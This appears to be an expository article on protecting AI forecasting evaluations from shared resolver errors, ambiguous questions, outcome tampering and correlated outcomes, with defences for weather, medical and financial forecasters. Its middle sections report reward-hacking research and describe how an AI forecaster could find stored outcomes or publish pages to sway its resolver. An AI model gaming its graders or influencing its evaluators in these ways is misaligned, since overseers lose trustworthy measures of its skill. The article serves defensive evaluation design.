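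Some of the errors were systematic. The three main agents used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. On their own, the agents would not have cancelled any of the questions. A forecaster built on the same model might misread a question in the same way and get credit for it. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate forecaster in this test. Shared mistakes may have had nothing to do with that, but a resolver built on another company's model would remove the doubt.

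Forecasters can also exploit ambiguous wording. Suppose a question asks whether a company will "release" a product by 30 June, and the company gives it to a few customers on 28 June. A forecaster that has learned how the resolver treats such cases can score well without knowing any more about the company. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to reject ambiguous questions in advance. They estimate that about 4% of the remaining questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

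### Tampering with the record

Someone can also change the recorded outcome without changing the event. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass about 64°F on 15 April. A sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden spike that no other station in the area recorded, and the trader made a $21,398 profit. Police were investigating possible tampering, and online commentators suggested that someone might have used a lighter or a hairdryer. Polymarket now uses a sensor at a different airport.

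Moving to another sensor doesn't solve the problem, because someone could tamper with that one too. With the median of several stations, a cheat would have to tamper with most of them. Kalshi, another prediction market, will check some of its weather outcomes against data from The Weather Company (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). An outside source helps most if it draws on many instruments and has no stake in the result.

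An AI forecaster may have tools that let it find the answer or influence how the question is resolved. In a backtest or in training on past events, it might find a file of outcomes. In live use, it might publish a web page that the resolver later reads. AI agents look for similar shortcuts in other work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as data processing and found that they took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. Limiting their access cut the overall rate by 87.7% without reducing their success at the tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every newer coding model tested tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

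Neither study used forecasting questions. There seems to be no comparable measurement of how often forecasting agents search for recorded outcomes, and no documented case of one tampering with its resolver. Developers still have good reason to take precautions, since coding agents and forecasting agents often use the same models. Developers can store outcomes where the forecaster can't reach them, hide the forecaster's forecasts and reasoning from the resolver, and log everything the forecaster opens.

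A forecaster can also exploit a flawed resolver without any tools. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small language model to write code, using a simple statistical grader that never ran the code. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but the true score from running the code peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. When they regularly refitted the grader using the true results for 10% of recent answers, the final true score was 0.397. It was 0.288 when a language model supplied those results instead, and 0.460 when they trained directly on the true results. These are single runs on programming problems, but they suggest that checking even a small share of outcomes properly can prevent much of the damage.

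Such checks are practical for forecasting questions. The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking 100 questions takes about 22 hours. Choosing the questions at random prevents a forecaster from learning which ones won't be checked.

### Defences for weather, medicine and finance

Mistakes have different consequences in different fields. Xu and colleagues point out that a single measure of error can't compare a late medical warning with an unprofitable trade, and that people judge financial forecasts by the returns they produce as well as their scores. The best defences against inflated scores therefore depend on the field.

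A weather assistant should forecast for every station on every day so it can't choose easy questions. The natural reference is the forecast the public weather service had already issued, and comparing against it also exposes copying. Several instruments should record the outcomes. Rank is less of a problem here because a year contains many fairly separate weather events, although a developer should count a week-long heatwave as one event rather than seven.

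For a medical assistant, the greatest danger is that the choice of patients could raise its score. The hospital should score the assistant's forecasts for every admitted patient and use its existing risk score as the reference. The outcome should also be hard to misrecord. Death within 30 days is much safer than a diagnosis by a doctor who has seen the forecast, because the forecast could influence the diagnosis. If the outcome has to be a diagnosis, someone who hasn't seen the forecast should make it.

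For financial assistants, it is most important to compare each forecast with the market price at the time it was made. Assistants should also forecast a fixed list of assets on fixed dates, since otherwise they can wait for easy cases. Correlated outcomes are the hardest problem, because a single interest-rate shock can decide hundreds of forecasts at once. An investor who picks the top-ranked assistant after such a shock may just be picking the one that bet on it, so forecasts from several unrelated periods are better evidence of skill than a long list from one period.
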